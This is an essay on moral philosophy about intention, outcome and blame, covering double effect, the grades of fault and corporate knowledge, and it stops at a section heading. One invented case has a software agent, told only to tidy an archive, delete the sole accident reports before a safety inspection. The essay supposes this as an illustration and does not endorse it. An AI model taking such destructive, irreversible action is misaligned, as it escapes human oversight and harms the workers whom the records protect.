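# Intention and Outcome in Moral Responsibility When the Agent's Mind Is Uncertain

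## What responsibility, intention and outcome mean here

An agent is morally responsible for something they did when their relation to it makes praise or blame fitting. "Responsibility" can also mean a duty, such as a parent's responsibility to feed a child, or simple causation, as when a frozen pipe is responsible for a flood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* separates the moral sense from the causal one with the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. The person caused the explosion but may deserve no blame for it.

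On an intention-based account, an agent's responsibility for harm depends on what the agent meant to bring about. On an outcome-based account, it depends on what the act brought about, whatever the agent meant. A successful poisoner is responsible on both accounts, but a careful driver who injures someone when the brakes fail without warning is responsible only on the outcome-based one. Choosing between the accounts is harder when nobody can tell what the agent meant, and harder still when nobody can tell whether the agent can have intentions at all.

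### One case, four questions

In an invented case, a warehouse company keeps a folder of accident reports, six of which concern the same conveyor belt. An inspector is due to read them on Monday, but by Sunday night the folder is gone and no copy exists. The inspector finds nothing to read, the belt keeps running, and a month later it breaks a seventh worker's wrist.

Suppose first that Ruth, a records clerk, deletes the folder by hand on Friday evening and afterwards declines to say why.

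Or suppose the company deletes the reports through the actions of several departments. The safety department moved the reports into a shared archive in the spring. The IT department, short of disk space, set up a weekend job that deletes anything in the archive more than a year old. The front office, which had the inspector's letter, asked IT to finish its maintenance before Monday so that the network would be running for a visitor. Nobody knew both what the inspector wanted to read and what the weekend job would delete.

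Or suppose a manager types "tidy the archive" into a software agent and goes home. The agent is a program that can open, move and delete files without further instruction. It deletes the folder. It had access to the office calendar, which listed the inspection.

The loss is the same each time. People often treat four questions as one, although their answers can differ: whether the deletion was wrong, whether the agent deserves blame for it, who must pay for the broken wrist, and whether somebody should restrain the agent so that it cannot do the same again.

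An act is wrong if the agent ought not to have done it, and an agent is blameworthy if it deserves blame for the act or its result. Destroying the only safety records on the eve of an inspection seems wrong in all three versions, at least if wrongness doesn't depend on the agent's thoughts. If Ruth believed, with good reason, that the folder held duplicates, she acted wrongly but has an excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) defines an excuse as a consideration that blocks blame for an agent who has acted wrongly. The same entry describes Ishtiyaque Haji and Michael Zimmerman's view that an agent who believes she is doing wrong can deserve blame even if the act was in fact harmless or right.

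Liability is a duty to pay, repair or bear a penalty, and it can exist without blameworthiness. The company may owe the injured worker money even though every employee acted in good faith. Criminal law usually requires fault, but the *Model Penal Code*, a template that many American states have drawn on, generally drops this requirement for the minor offences it classes as violations. Such penalties are a form of strict liability, which is liability for causing a harm without proof of fault.

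Restraint concerns the future, so the manager has reason to take away the program's power to delete files whether or not the program deserves blame or punishment. A few philosophers have tried to explain blame by its future effects too. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking whose behavior punishment or reward would influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Jay Wallace objected that this account leaves out the attitude involved in blame, which is directed at a particular person for a past wrong. The approach can also imply that we should treat someone we know is innocent as guilty if the effects would be good enough. Nearly everyone who writes about what a blameworthy agent must know takes the backward-looking view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*.

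### When an agent deserves blame

Philosophers usually hold that blame requires both control and awareness, and that the two together are enough. Ruth lacks control if a seizure drops her hand onto the delete key. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four things that a blameworthy agent seemingly must be aware of: what she is doing, its moral significance, its possible consequences, and the existence of an alternative. By this account, Ruth must know that she is deleting accident reports rather than emptying the recycle bin, see that this is wrong or at least see the features that make it wrong, realise that somebody may be harmed, and believe that she could leave the folder alone.

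Philosophers dispute almost every item on that list. One dispute is whether the awareness has to be conscious at the moment of acting. A babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and serves the wrong food seems to deserve blame, even though she never thought of the allergy that evening. If so, stored knowledge is enough. Some philosophers go further and say that the mere capacity to have known is enough.

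Ignorance does not always excuse, either. Suppose Ruth did not know what was in the folder because she had thrown away the memo that explained it without reading it. Most philosophers would then trace her blame to her throwing away the memo, and they call such blame derivative because it comes from an earlier fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a pilot who begins take-off without releasing the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still on the ground. She does not know that the lock is on, but she is still to blame if she is to blame for not knowing.

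### Where the two accounts disagree

An intention can be harmful or harmless, and so can an outcome, which makes four combinations. Psychologists use these combinations in experiments. In a vignette from *Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia*, Grace puts a white powder in a friend's coffee. In some versions she believes it is sugar and in others poison, and the friend either lives or dies. The table shows the four combinations for Ruth, where the harmful outcome is that the inspector never sees the reports.

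| Combination | What Ruth does | Intention-based account | Outcome-based account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended harm | She deletes the only reports to hide them, and the inspector never sees them | Responsible | Responsible |
| Accident | She takes the only reports for duplicates, and the inspector never sees them | Not responsible | Responsible |
| Failed attempt | She deletes the reports to hide them, but a backup restores them before Monday | Responsible | Not responsible |
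| Harmless act | She deletes real duplicates to save space | Not responsible | Not responsible |

The accounts agree in the rows where intention and outcome match, which *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* labels intentional harm and no harm. They disagree about the accident and the failed attempt. Both accounts explain intentional harms, which fill most discussions of guilt, so these cases can't help decide between them. The failed attempt also involves what philosophers call moral luck. Ruth presses the same key with the same aim whether or not the deletion succeeds, and the only difference is a backup she doesn't know about.

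### Intention, its neighbours and the grades of fault

An intention is what the agent aims to bring about, either as an end or as a means to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes three uses of the word. Ruth may intend on Wednesday to delete a folder on Friday, delete it intentionally on Friday, and do so with the intention of keeping it from the inspector. An intention-based account of responsibility relies mainly on the third use, the aim with which someone acts.

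A motive is the feeling behind the aim. Ruth may want to hide the reports out of loyalty to her manager or fear for her job, but her intention is the same either way. Mill drew this distinction in a footnote to *Utilitarianism*, replying to a critic who imagined a tyrant saving his enemy from drowning in order to torture him. Mill answered that the tyrant differs from a kind rescuer in intention as well as motive, so his rescue is the first step of a different act. Mill held that a motive that leaves the act unchanged does not affect the act's morality, though it does affect our estimate of the person.

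Foresight is the expectation that an effect will or may follow. Knowledge is the firmer state of being aware that something is so. Philosophers often require less than strict knowledge for blame, and a case from Gideon Rosen shows why. Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. He had no good reason to trust the label, so he did not strictly know that the powder was arsenic. But he correctly believed that it was, and he is no less to blame than if he had known.

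An agent can foresee an effect without intending it. The entry on intention borrows an example from Elizabeth Anscombe in which a man paid to pump water into a house learns that the water is poisoned but carries on because he wants his wages. He intends the water to reach the house, while the deaths are a foreseen side effect. The entry adds that he still poisons the household *intentionally*, so ordinary usage does not match this distinction exactly. The doctrine of double effect concerns whether the distinction matters morally.

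Criminal law grades fault by these states of mind. The *Model Penal Code* has four grades, ordered from most to least culpable, and Ruth could fit any of them.

- Purpose: it is her conscious object to cause the result. She deletes the reports so that the inspector cannot read them.
- Knowledge: she is aware that the result is practically certain. She deletes them to free disk space, fully aware that the inspector will have nothing to read.
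- Recklessness: she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. She suspects that these may be the only copies, and deletes them without checking.
- Negligence: she should have been aware of such a risk and was not. The folder's name is "Accidents, originals", and it never occurs to her to read it.

For the lower two grades, the Code also requires a gross deviation from proper conduct. A higher grade always satisfies a requirement for a lower one. Where a statute names no grade, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness. An agent who is aware of a high probability that a fact holds counts as knowing it, even if she avoided confirming it, unless she actually believes that it does not hold.

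Only purpose is an intention in the strict sense. Knowledge and recklessness depend on what the agent believed. Negligence depends on what she failed to notice, which a court judges by an objective standard, namely what a reasonable person would have noticed in her place. Anyone who defends an intention-based account must therefore decide how many of these states it covers. An account limited to purpose would excuse the man at the pump, but one that extends to negligence is no longer about what the agent meant.

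### Actual, expected and foreseeable outcomes

"Outcome" also has three senses. The actual outcome is what happened. The expected outcome is the sum of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose running the belt for a month without an inspection carries a one-in-twenty chance of one broken wrist. The actual outcome is then one broken wrist or none, while the expected outcome is 0.05 of a broken wrist however the month turns out. The foreseeable outcome is what a reasonably attentive agent in that position would have anticipated.

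Responsibility, intention and outcome have long been distinguished in the debate over consequentialism, the family of theories on which the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism illustrates the distinctions with several cases. Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes in a freak accident. If actual consequences determine whether an act is right, she acted wrongly. Some utilitarians accept this and call it blameless wrongdoing. Bob feeds his children a hamburger without noticing that it is rotten. He does not foresee their illness, but he easily could have. Carol notices the rot and serves the meat anyway, hoping no one gets ill, so she foresees the danger without intending the harm. Their son Don is too young to know that bad meat makes people ill. When he feeds it to his sister, her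 illness is likely, but he could not have foreseen it.

The cases are about wrongness, but the same choice arises for responsibility. On the simplest outcome-based account, responsibility depends on the actual result. If its defender uses foreseeable results instead, Ruth is responsible for the accident only when a reasonable clerk would have seen the danger, which is nearly the test for negligence. Much of the apparent difference between the two accounts depends on which version of each a writer means.

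### Not knowing which intention, and not knowing whether there is one

Ruth will not say why she deleted the folder. She may have wanted to hide the reports or free disk space, or she may have made a mistake. She is clearly capable of intentions, but it is unclear which one she had. This kind of doubt is content uncertainty. It is common, and a confession does not always remove it. Rosen, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes of "the opacity of the mind—of other minds and even of one's own mind". He worries in particular that it is hard to tell a person who defies her own moral judgement from one who has talked herself out of it by the time she acts.

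Existence uncertainty is doubt about whether an agent, such as an animal, a corporation or a piece of software, has intentions at all. Resolving that doubt would not settle whether the agent is to blame. A dog that runs off with a shoe may well intend to, but people generally think that animals and very young children lack the capacities that moral responsibility requires.

The law has mostly avoided this problem with corporations. The *Model Penal Code* includes them among its "persons" where relevant, and the US Supreme Court held in 1909 that a corporation can bear the knowledge and purposes of its agents. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, a law review article, points out that a company could evade that rule by dividing its staff into compartments so that no employee ever had full knowledge of the illegal act. The article traces the courts' response to this loophole back to the First Circuit's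 decision in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On thirty-one occasions a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that sum, and the bank had not filed the reports that federal law required. The jury convicted the bank of wilfully failing to file them, but acquitted the customer, and also acquitted two former head tellers of helping the bank to break the law.

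The doctrine that grew from the case holds that a company knows the sum of what its employees know, even if no single employee knows it all. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), an article by the law firm Covington, describes the doctrine as appearing only sporadically in the case law. Applied to the warehouse, the doctrine would mean that the company knew the weekend job was going to delete what the inspector wanted. It would not show that the company had a purpose or a mind, but a court that only needs to assign liability can leave both questions open.

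Content and existence uncertainty need different treatment because evidence about what an agent intended may reveal little about whether it has intentions at all. The probability that an agent meant to hide the reports is the probability that it has intentions, multiplied by the probability that, if it has them, hiding the reports was one of them. For Ruth, the first probability is practically 1, so only the second is in doubt, and ordinary evidence bears on it, such as her messages, her habits and what she stood to lose. For the software agent, suppose an observer estimates these probabilities at 0.3 and 0.8, which gives 0.24. If the program deletes another folder on the eve of another inspection, the 0.8 may rise to 0.95. The 0.3 may hardly change, since a program with no intentions could produce the same pattern, for instance by clearing files before every visit on the calendar. More evidence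 of this kind will not help settle whether the program has intentions until somebody has said what an intention in a program would consist of.

The usual remedies for doubt also work differently for the program. When the evidence doesn't settle whether Ruth intended the result, a court can give her the benefit of the doubt, which protects a person from undeserved blame, or it can convict her on the basis of recklessness if it can prove that. With the program, there may be nobody for the benefit of the doubt to protect. Relying on recklessness doesn't avoid the problem, because consciously disregarding a risk requires a mind just as aiming at a result does. Even negligence, which requires no particular thought, assumes an agent that could and should have noticed the danger.

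## Intention, and whether it makes an act wrong

To find out what Ruth intended when she deleted the folder, we would have to ask why she did it. Elizabeth Anscombe built her account of intention on that question. In her book *Intention* (1957), she held that people act intentionally when we can sensibly ask them "Why are you doing that?" as a request for their reason. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, reads the book as first of all an account of doing something on purpose. If Ruth says that she didn't know she was deleting anything, or that her hand jerked, she rejects the question and so denies that she deleted the folder intentionally. If she says "no particular reason", she accepts the question, so the deletion still counts as intentional.

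Anscombe also pointed out that an act can be intentional under one description and not under another, so we can't say whether someone acted intentionally without first choosing a description. On Friday evening, Ruth presses a key, deletes a folder, destroys the only copies of six accident reports and leaves the inspector with nothing to read. For Anscombe these are four descriptions of one act. If Ruth thinks the reports are duplicates, she intentionally deletes the folder but does not intentionally destroy the only copies, because she doesn't know she is doing so.

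Asking "Why?" repeatedly shows how an agent's aims fit together. Ruth pressed the key to delete the folder, deleted the folder to keep it from the inspector, and kept it from the inspector to keep the belt running. Michael Thompson notes in his entry on Anscombe in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (1998) that an agent reasons in the reverse order of these answers. Ruth would have started from the aim of keeping the belt running and worked back to pressing the key.

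The same entry describes Anscombe's comparison between a shopper's list and a list made by a detective who follows him round the shop. If the basket and the list don't match, the shopper changes the basket's contents, while the detective corrects his list. An intention is like the shopper's list, and a prediction is like the detective's. If Ruth merely expects the inspector to find nothing and he finds a copy, her expectation was wrong, but if she intends him to find nothing, she has a reason to get rid of the copy.

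People also intend things they have not yet begun to do. Some philosophers reduce such intentions to desires and beliefs, so that Ruth intends to hide the reports if she wants them hidden and believes that deleting them will work. Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, rejects the reduction because people are "planning creatures" who often settle in advance what they will do. Ruth can rationally want both to hide the reports and to stay out of trouble by leaving them alone, but she cannot rationally plan to do both. Bratman holds that plans must be consistent with one another and with the planner's beliefs. They must also have what he calls means-end coherence. If Ruth intends to hide the reports by Monday and believes that she can do so only by getting the archive password first, she must at some point either intend to get the password or give up the plan.

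### Telling a means from a side effect

Philosophers usually test the distinction between means and side effects by comparing two bombers. *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan, 2009) uses a version in which each bomber is fighting in a just war and bombs a military facility next to a children's hospital, destroying both buildings. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber wants the children to die so that the enemy will be frightened into surrender, and he aims at the facility only because hitting it will cause an explosion big enough to demolish the hospital.

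Many versions of the story give the two bombers different targets. Di Nucci objects in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* that differences like this in the bombers' situations, rather than their intentions, may explain the moral contrast. McMahan's version avoids this problem by keeping the movements, the target and the deaths the same.

Jonathan Bennett proposed distinguishing the two bombers by asking whether each would have gone ahead if he had believed that no civilians would die. The answer depends on which of his other beliefs also change. If none do, both go ahead, since the terror bomber still believes that the enemy will be terrified and the tactical bomber still believes that he will destroy the facility. If every causally connected belief changes, neither goes ahead. The terror bomber no longer expects terror, and the tactical bomber infers that his bombs will miss, because he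 believes that he can't destroy the facility without killing anyone. The test separates them only if we change their beliefs about the effects of the deaths but not their beliefs about what would have to happen to cause them. Then the terror bomber calls off his raid and the tactical bomber goes ahead. Formal definitions of intention that rely on causal models use a similar test.

Bratman found the difference between the bombers in how they plan. The terror bomber has to work out how to kill the children. If he is also considering a troop movement that has military advantages of its own but would lead the enemy to evacuate the hospital, he must reject it because it would defeat his plan. The tactical bomber can order the same movement without disrupting his plan. The terror bomber will also adjust his conduct to make sure that the children die, so he has reason to fly a second raid if they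 survive the first.

Bennett accepted that the terror bomber and the tactical bomber differ in what they intend, but doubted that this difference matters morally. The tactical bomber evades the air defences, repairs his bombsight and overcomes political resistance to carry out a raid that he knows will kill the children. He will even be glad to hear of many deaths, because they are evidence that he hit the target. Neither man wants the deaths for their own sake, and each would prefer to reach his goal without them. Bratman's test shows what each bomber is committed to, but anyone who wants to excuse the tactical bomber still needs an argument that the terror bomber's commitment to the deaths makes his killing worse.

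### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect is the traditional attempt to give this difference moral weight. It permits a person to cause some harms as side effects of pursuing a good end, even when causing them as a means to that end would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence, provided he does not intend the death and uses no more force than he needs. Augustine had earlier held that private killing in self-defence was wrong. In 1949 Joseph Mangan set out four conditions that an act with a good and a bad effect must meet, and the table applies them to McMahan's bombers.

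| Condition | Tactical bomber | Terror bomber |
|---|---|---|
| The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent | Met, if attacking a military facility in a just war is acceptable | Met on the same description of the act |
| The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one | Met: he aims at the loss of the facility | Not met: he aims at the deaths |
| The bad effect does not produce the good one | Met: he expects victory from the loss of the facility | Not met: he expects victory from terror at the deaths |
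| The reason for allowing the bad effect is grave enough | Met, if the facility is important enough | Met to the same degree, if ending the war counts equally |

The bombers differ only on the second and third conditions, both of which concern the bomber's plan. Michael Walzer added that people who foresee harm must try to reduce it, even at some risk or loss to themselves. A tactical bomber who could spare the hospital by flying lower into anti-aircraft fire may therefore have to do so.

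The doctrine does not permit every harm that an agent merely foresees. A doctor who treated the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine could not defend himself by saying that he aimed only to relieve the pain, since relieving it is not a grave enough reason to cause death. The doctrine also need not imply that intending harm is always wrong. A surgeon may amputate a leg to save a life. Traditional Catholic teaching absolutely forbids killing an innocent person as a means. Secular versions can be weaker, requiring only a better justification for harm as a means than for the same harm as a side effect. Ralph Wedgwood defends a weaker version, on which there is normally a stronger reason against an act if its bad effect is intended.

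An agent cannot satisfy the doctrine of double effect by misdescribing his intentions to himself. First Things' *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect* quotes a rebuke to people who try this, which says it is "nonsense to pretend" that one does not intend the means one has chosen. Applying the doctrine therefore depends on being able to identify the means the agent actually chose.

### Could the bomber intend only that the civilians seem dead?

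Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, showed how hard it can be to separate what people intend from what they only foresee. She imagined explorers trapped in a cave by a fat man stuck in its mouth while flood water rises. They have a stick of dynamite, and they might argue that they intend only to blast him out of the opening and foresee his death as a side effect. In a passage that Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) quote at length in *Quinn on Double Effect*, Foot says that defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse. They could reply that anything very close to what the explorers are aiming at counts as part of their aim. But then they have to say how close is close enough, and Foot expected them to find this difficult. This difficulty is now known as the problem of closeness.

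Bennett raised the same problem about the terror bomber. To frighten the enemy, the bomber needs the civilians to seem dead only until the war ends. If they came back to life afterwards, his plan would still have worked. By Bennett's own test, then, the bomber doesn't intend their deaths, a conclusion Bennett considered absurd.

Bennett could find no principled way to avoid this result, because the same reasoning seems sensible in other cases. Suppose a politician breaks up a trade union to prevent a strike in December. He is sure the union will never recover, but he would have done the same if he had expected it to be back in January. We can reasonably say that he intends to disrupt the union for a month and merely foresees its permanent collapse. By the same reasoning, the bomber intends people to appear dead for a time and merely foresees that this will be permanent. Bennett concluded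 that the idea of intending something as a means was too unstable to rely on in his basic moral thinking, though he admitted that others might blame his standards instead.

*Plans and their Accomplishment* argues that the bomber intends the civilians' deaths because he makes them seem dead *by* making them dead, so their deaths are his chosen means. It concedes that this simple reply doesn't cover more sophisticated cases. In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994), McMahan had pointed out another problem. If the bomber intends the killing as a means of making people appear dead, then someone who kills an attacker may equally intend the killing as a means of stopping him. That would rule out the act of self-defence that Aquinas wanted to permit.

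Warren Quinn tried to explain why intention matters without relying on the closeness between the harm and what the agent intends. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) says an agent harms people through "direct agency" when he deliberately involves them in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and they are harmed as a result. The terror bomber does this whether he wants the civilians to be dead or only to appear dead, since either way he needs to do something to them. The explorers do the same to the fat man. The tactical bomber's agency is indirect because he doesn't need to involve the children. Quinn thought direct agency was harder to justify because it treats the victims as available for the agent's purposes, but he did not hold that it is always wrong.

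Fischer and his colleagues reply with an example. Jack is in the library and wants to ask Mary for a date, but Sam is sitting nearby. Jack makes up a story about music at the coffeehouse to get rid of him. Sam drives off, and a drunken driver kills him on the way. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something for his own purpose, violated Sam's right not to be deceived, and so contributed to his death. By Quinn's definition this is harmful direct agency, even though Jack only wanted Sam to leave.

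Quinn could tighten the definition by requiring that the harm come from the same feature of the victim's involvement that served the agent. Jack's act would then not count as direct, because he benefited from Sam's absence and Sam died on the road. But the terror bomber's act could be excluded in the same way, because he benefits from the civilians' seeming to be dead, while the harm is their actual death. To count the bomber's act as direct but not Jack's, Quinn would need to say how closely the useful feature and the harm must be connected, which is the same question Foot raised.

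Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, argues against Quinn's explanation of why direct agency is wrong. She says a person could perform some of the acts the doctrine is supposed to permit for the same objectionable reasons, so Quinn's explanation would condemn those acts too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear resolution of the closeness problem. In its example, one surgeon removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb and another performs an abortion to save the mother. Defenders of the doctrine want to say that only the second surgeon intends the death of the fetus, but their reasons for one verdict tend to undermine the other.

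### When every fact is known

Suppose a complete record of the terror bomber's thoughts shows that he is certain the civilians will die, that he needs them only to appear dead until the surrender, and that he would have flown the same mission if he had expected them to revive. Bennett's test implies that he does not intend their deaths, but any rule that counts closely connected effects as intended implies that he does. The record can't settle whether he intends the deaths, because the rules differ on what counts as intending, not on what he thought. Content uncertainty about Ruth is different, because her messages or a truthful confession could reduce it.

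Gilbert Harman suggested a partial way out, which Bennett discussed. A person who has never distinguished being dead from seeming dead has no thought of one apart from the other, so we should not credit him with intending only one of them. This preserves the usual verdict on an ordinary bomber. But a more reflective bomber, who has imagined his victims' resurrection, could still say that he did not intend their deaths. *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* (2023) calls him the "sophisticated" terror bomber. He is a problem for lawyers as well as philosophers, because double effect is supposed to support the distinction in humanitarian law between terror bombing and strategic bombing.

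Often every rule gives the same answer, as when Ruth deletes the reports so that the inspector cannot read them. The problem becomes serious when a harm is nearly inseparable from something useful to the agent. An observer may then decide the moral question first and describe the intention to fit. Experiments by Joshua Knobe suggest that people do this, since they are more likely to call an effect intentional when they disapprove of it.

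### The argument that permissibility does not depend on intention

Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon object to the doctrine of double effect even where everyone agrees about what the agent intended. Scanlon explains the objection in his part of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* (2000).

1. When people ask whether an act is permissible, they are asking what they may do. Someone deciding how to act must be able to use the answer.
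2. An act is impermissible when the reasons against it are decisive in the circumstances.
3. Those reasons are facts about the act and its circumstances, such as a promise already given or the number of people who will die.
4. The agent's own intention is not normally among them.
5. So if two agents face the same reasons, the same acts are permissible for both, whatever each intends.

Scanlon supports the second and third steps with the example of someone who breaks a promise for money. Afterwards, we might say that he was wrong to treat profit as a good enough reason. But if he had asked beforehand why he must keep his word, we would have answered "because you promised", not that breaking it would involve aiming at his own benefit. The remark about profit describes a fault in how he decided, while the act was wrong because he had promised.

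For the fourth step, Scanlon imagines a commander who asks the prime minister whether he may bomb a munitions plant when the raid will also kill civilians and weaken support for the war. Scanlon thinks it would be bizarre for the prime minister to reply that it depends on which of those effects the commander would be aiming at. Thomson likewise finds it absurd for a pilot to decide whether he may drop his bombs by "looking inward" for his intention in dropping them.

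Scanlon must then explain why terror bombing still seems wrong. He argues that war permits deadly force only for a military objective, with proper precautions and proportionate civilian losses. Civilians are not a military objective, even if killing them would shorten the war. A raid aimed only at them therefore lacks the justification it needs, whatever the pilot is thinking. He treats organ transplants the same way. Suppose a driver could easily restart a stalled car carrying medicine to a dying patient, but knows that the patient's organs would save five other people. The driver must help because the usefulness of the patient's organs does not justify an exception to the duty to rescue him, and this reason does not depend on the driver's intention.

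Scanlon's account implies, surprisingly, that McMahan's terror bomber acts permissibly whenever the tactical bomber's identical flight is permissible. On this account, a raid on the facility is permissible if it would be permissible with the facility as its only target, whatever the pilot intends. Scanlon can still condemn a raid on a hospital with no military facility nearby.

Scanlon accepts that intention can sometimes matter to permissibility. Suppose a woman describes her election strategy to a friend who secretly intends to run for the same office. The friend ought to stop the conversation. Scanlon says that the basic wrong is letting her go on confiding under a false impression, so the intention matters only because of what she had assumed. He allows that intention might play a larger role in other cases, and says that ruling this out would take a more general argument. Karol Wołk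 objects that Scanlon's later criticism targets an absolutist doctrine on which permissibility depends solely on intention. The traditional doctrine has always included a proportionality condition, which an act can fail however good the agent's aim.

### Meaning, blame and motive

Thomson thinks her opponents confuse whether a person may do something with whether doing it shows the person to be bad. She describes a doctor who hates her patient. The patient is dying in great pain and wants the only drug that will relieve it, which will also kill him. The doctor gives it to him, delighted at the thought of being rid of him. The doctor has a serious moral fault, but Thomson denies that it was wrong for her to give the drug, or that the patient should have had to wait for a kinder doctor to come on duty.

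Scanlon developed this separation in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). Besides its permissibility, an act has what he calls a meaning, which depends on the agent's reasons for doing it. Grover explains in a review of the book that it is the meaning that bears on blame. The hateful doctor and a kind one give the same injection, but the patient's family could reasonably resent the first and thank the second. For Scanlon, to call someone blameworthy is to say that her act shows an attitude towards others that damages the relations they can have with her, so the injection alone is not enough to judge a doctor blameworthy.

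Even here, the line between means and side effects may matter less than the doctrine of double effect suggests. Our opinion of a person plainly depends on her ultimate ends and on what she is willing to accept in pursuing them. But Scanlon takes seriously Bennett's objection that it is less clear whether we should think worse of someone who uses a harm than of someone who knowingly accepts the same harm. We condemn the hateful doctor for wanting the patient dead for its own sake, and neither bomber wants deaths for their own sake. If Bennett is right, Ruth might deserve about as much blame for knowingly leaving the inspector with nothing to read as for deleting the reports to bring that about.

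Mill draws the line differently, between intention and motive. Hatred is a motive, so he would agree with Thomson that a doctor's hatred does not by itself make an injection wrong. But he held that an act's morality depends on its intention, and he judged a tyrant's rescue of his enemy from the water by the torture the tyrant intended to follow it. Scanlon can instead say that the rescue is permissible and the torture is not, and that the tyrant's intention is evidence of what he will do next, which Scanlon calls the predictive significance of intention. That evidence gives bystanders a reason to get the rescued man away from the tyrant, even though the rescue itself was not wrong.

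### What defenders of double effect reply

McMahan thinks the picture of a pilot searching his own mind misrepresents double effect, the view it is meant to ridicule. Conscientious people usually decide whether an act is permissible before they form an intention, so they have no intention yet to inspect. A terror bomber who asks for advice already has a reason for dropping the bombs, and may want to know whether it is permissible to act *for that reason*. A defender of double effect can tell him that the children's deaths count against the raid and that he must not treat them as a reason for it.

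Thomson's most awkward case for her opponents concerns Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he believes is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson says that he may surely give it to her, even though he intends to kill her. McMahan replies that Alfred may give it to her, but not with that intention, and that his unwillingness to act on a better intention does not make it permissible to act on the bad one. McMahan also thinks that Alfred's false belief confuses the matter. An act can be permissible relative to the facts, to the available evidence or to the agent's beliefs, so giving the same dose can be permissible by one of these standards and impermissible by another.

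Scanlon replies that permissibility concerns the options an agent can choose between, and people can't choose what to see as a reason. If Alfred can't choose a better reason for giving the medicine, telling him to act on one is useless. McMahan tests this on someone who could easily save a stranger's life but is indifferent to her and would gain nothing by it. Her need is the only reason to save her, and he doesn't see it as a reason. By Scanlon's reasoning, he could not choose to save her, so it could not be wrong for him to let her die, which McMahan considers absurd. McMahan concludes that we can expect people to deliberate about their reasons and act on acceptable ones, even though they can't pick their reasons at will. His objection seems to me stronger against Scanlon's reply than against Scanlon's original argument, which doesn't rely on any claim about what people can choose to see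 as a reason.

Frances Kamm raises another objection on the critics' behalf. If the tactical bomber may drop his bombs, the children have no grounds to object when the terror bomber drops the same bombs in the same place, because the effect on them is the same. McMahan answers with a case in which an enemy is about to murder a man. A bystander could save him only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of her own bones, so she may let him die. Instead she shoots him herself, a moment before the enemy would have, so that his organs stay fit for transplant. He is no worse off than if she had done nothing, yet he seems to have had a right that she not kill him. Most opponents of double effect who are not consequentialists agree that killing is worse than letting die. McMahan argues that they can't easily dismiss intention as merely a fact about the agent when they rely on another such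 fact here.

The two sides also disagree about a runaway trolley. A bystander can turn it away from five people onto a side track that loops back towards them. On the loop it will hit and kill one person, whose body is all that will stop it from reaching the five. Thomson and Scanlon think that she may turn it, even though she uses the one person's body as a means. McMahan has never shared this intuition. He thinks that if she found, after throwing the switch, that she could free the person on the loop, she would have to free him, even though the five would then die. If so, he finds it hard to see how she could have been allowed to send the trolley at him. Since each side starts from a different intuition, the case is weak evidence for either.

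Other defenders change what the doctrine is about. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, argues that Thomson and others misunderstand how intention enters the doctrine, and answers them by distinguishing types of act from particular acts. Frugé (2019), in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, responds to the same complaint by appealing to possible intentions. One could develop such a proposal by asking whether anyone could do this act in these circumstances for a good enough end, with the harm as a side effect. Alfred would then be permitted to give the medicine, since a loving husband could give it. This removes the absurdity Thomson complained of, but it also concedes much of her view, because we no longer need to know what Alfred himself intended. *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* instead keeps the actual intention,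 arguing that permissibility depends partly on how an act shapes the agent's character.

### Judging an act without reading the mind

If Thomson and Scanlon are right, we can usually tell whether an act was wrong without knowing what the agent intended. Ruth's folder held the only records of six accidents, and an inspector was about to read them. Those facts gave her a strong reason to keep the folder, and neither a shortage of disk space nor loyalty to a manager outweighed it. She hasn't said which of those motivated her, but deleting the folder was wrong either way.

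If wrongness depends on the evidence available to her, it still matters whether the folder was labelled and whether she could have checked for copies. An investigator can establish both facts from the computer and the office rules. The investigator has to find out what was in her mind only if wrongness depends on what she believed, and even then her aims don't matter.

If McMahan is right, we sometimes cannot tell whether an act is wrong until we know the intention, as with two identical flights over the same hospital. But he accepts that the intention matters less to other people than to the agent. He imagines a commander with two pilots, one well-meaning but likely to miss and the other skilled but willing to fly only to kill the children. McMahan thinks the commander may send the skilled pilot if the facility is important enough to justify the raid, even though that pilot will act wrongly.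 So on his view, as on Thomson's, a person deciding whether to allow or prevent someone else's act should look mainly at its effects.

To decide whether someone is to blame, we have to know something about their state of mind. We can't blame Ruth for hiding the reports unless we know she meant to hide them, or for carelessness unless we know what she overlooked and why. If several departments of the warehouse company together cause the same deletion, we can still say that the records should have been kept. But whether the company deserves blame depends on whether it had reasons of its own, and we can't learn that from the missing folder.

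## Outcome, and whether luck changes blame

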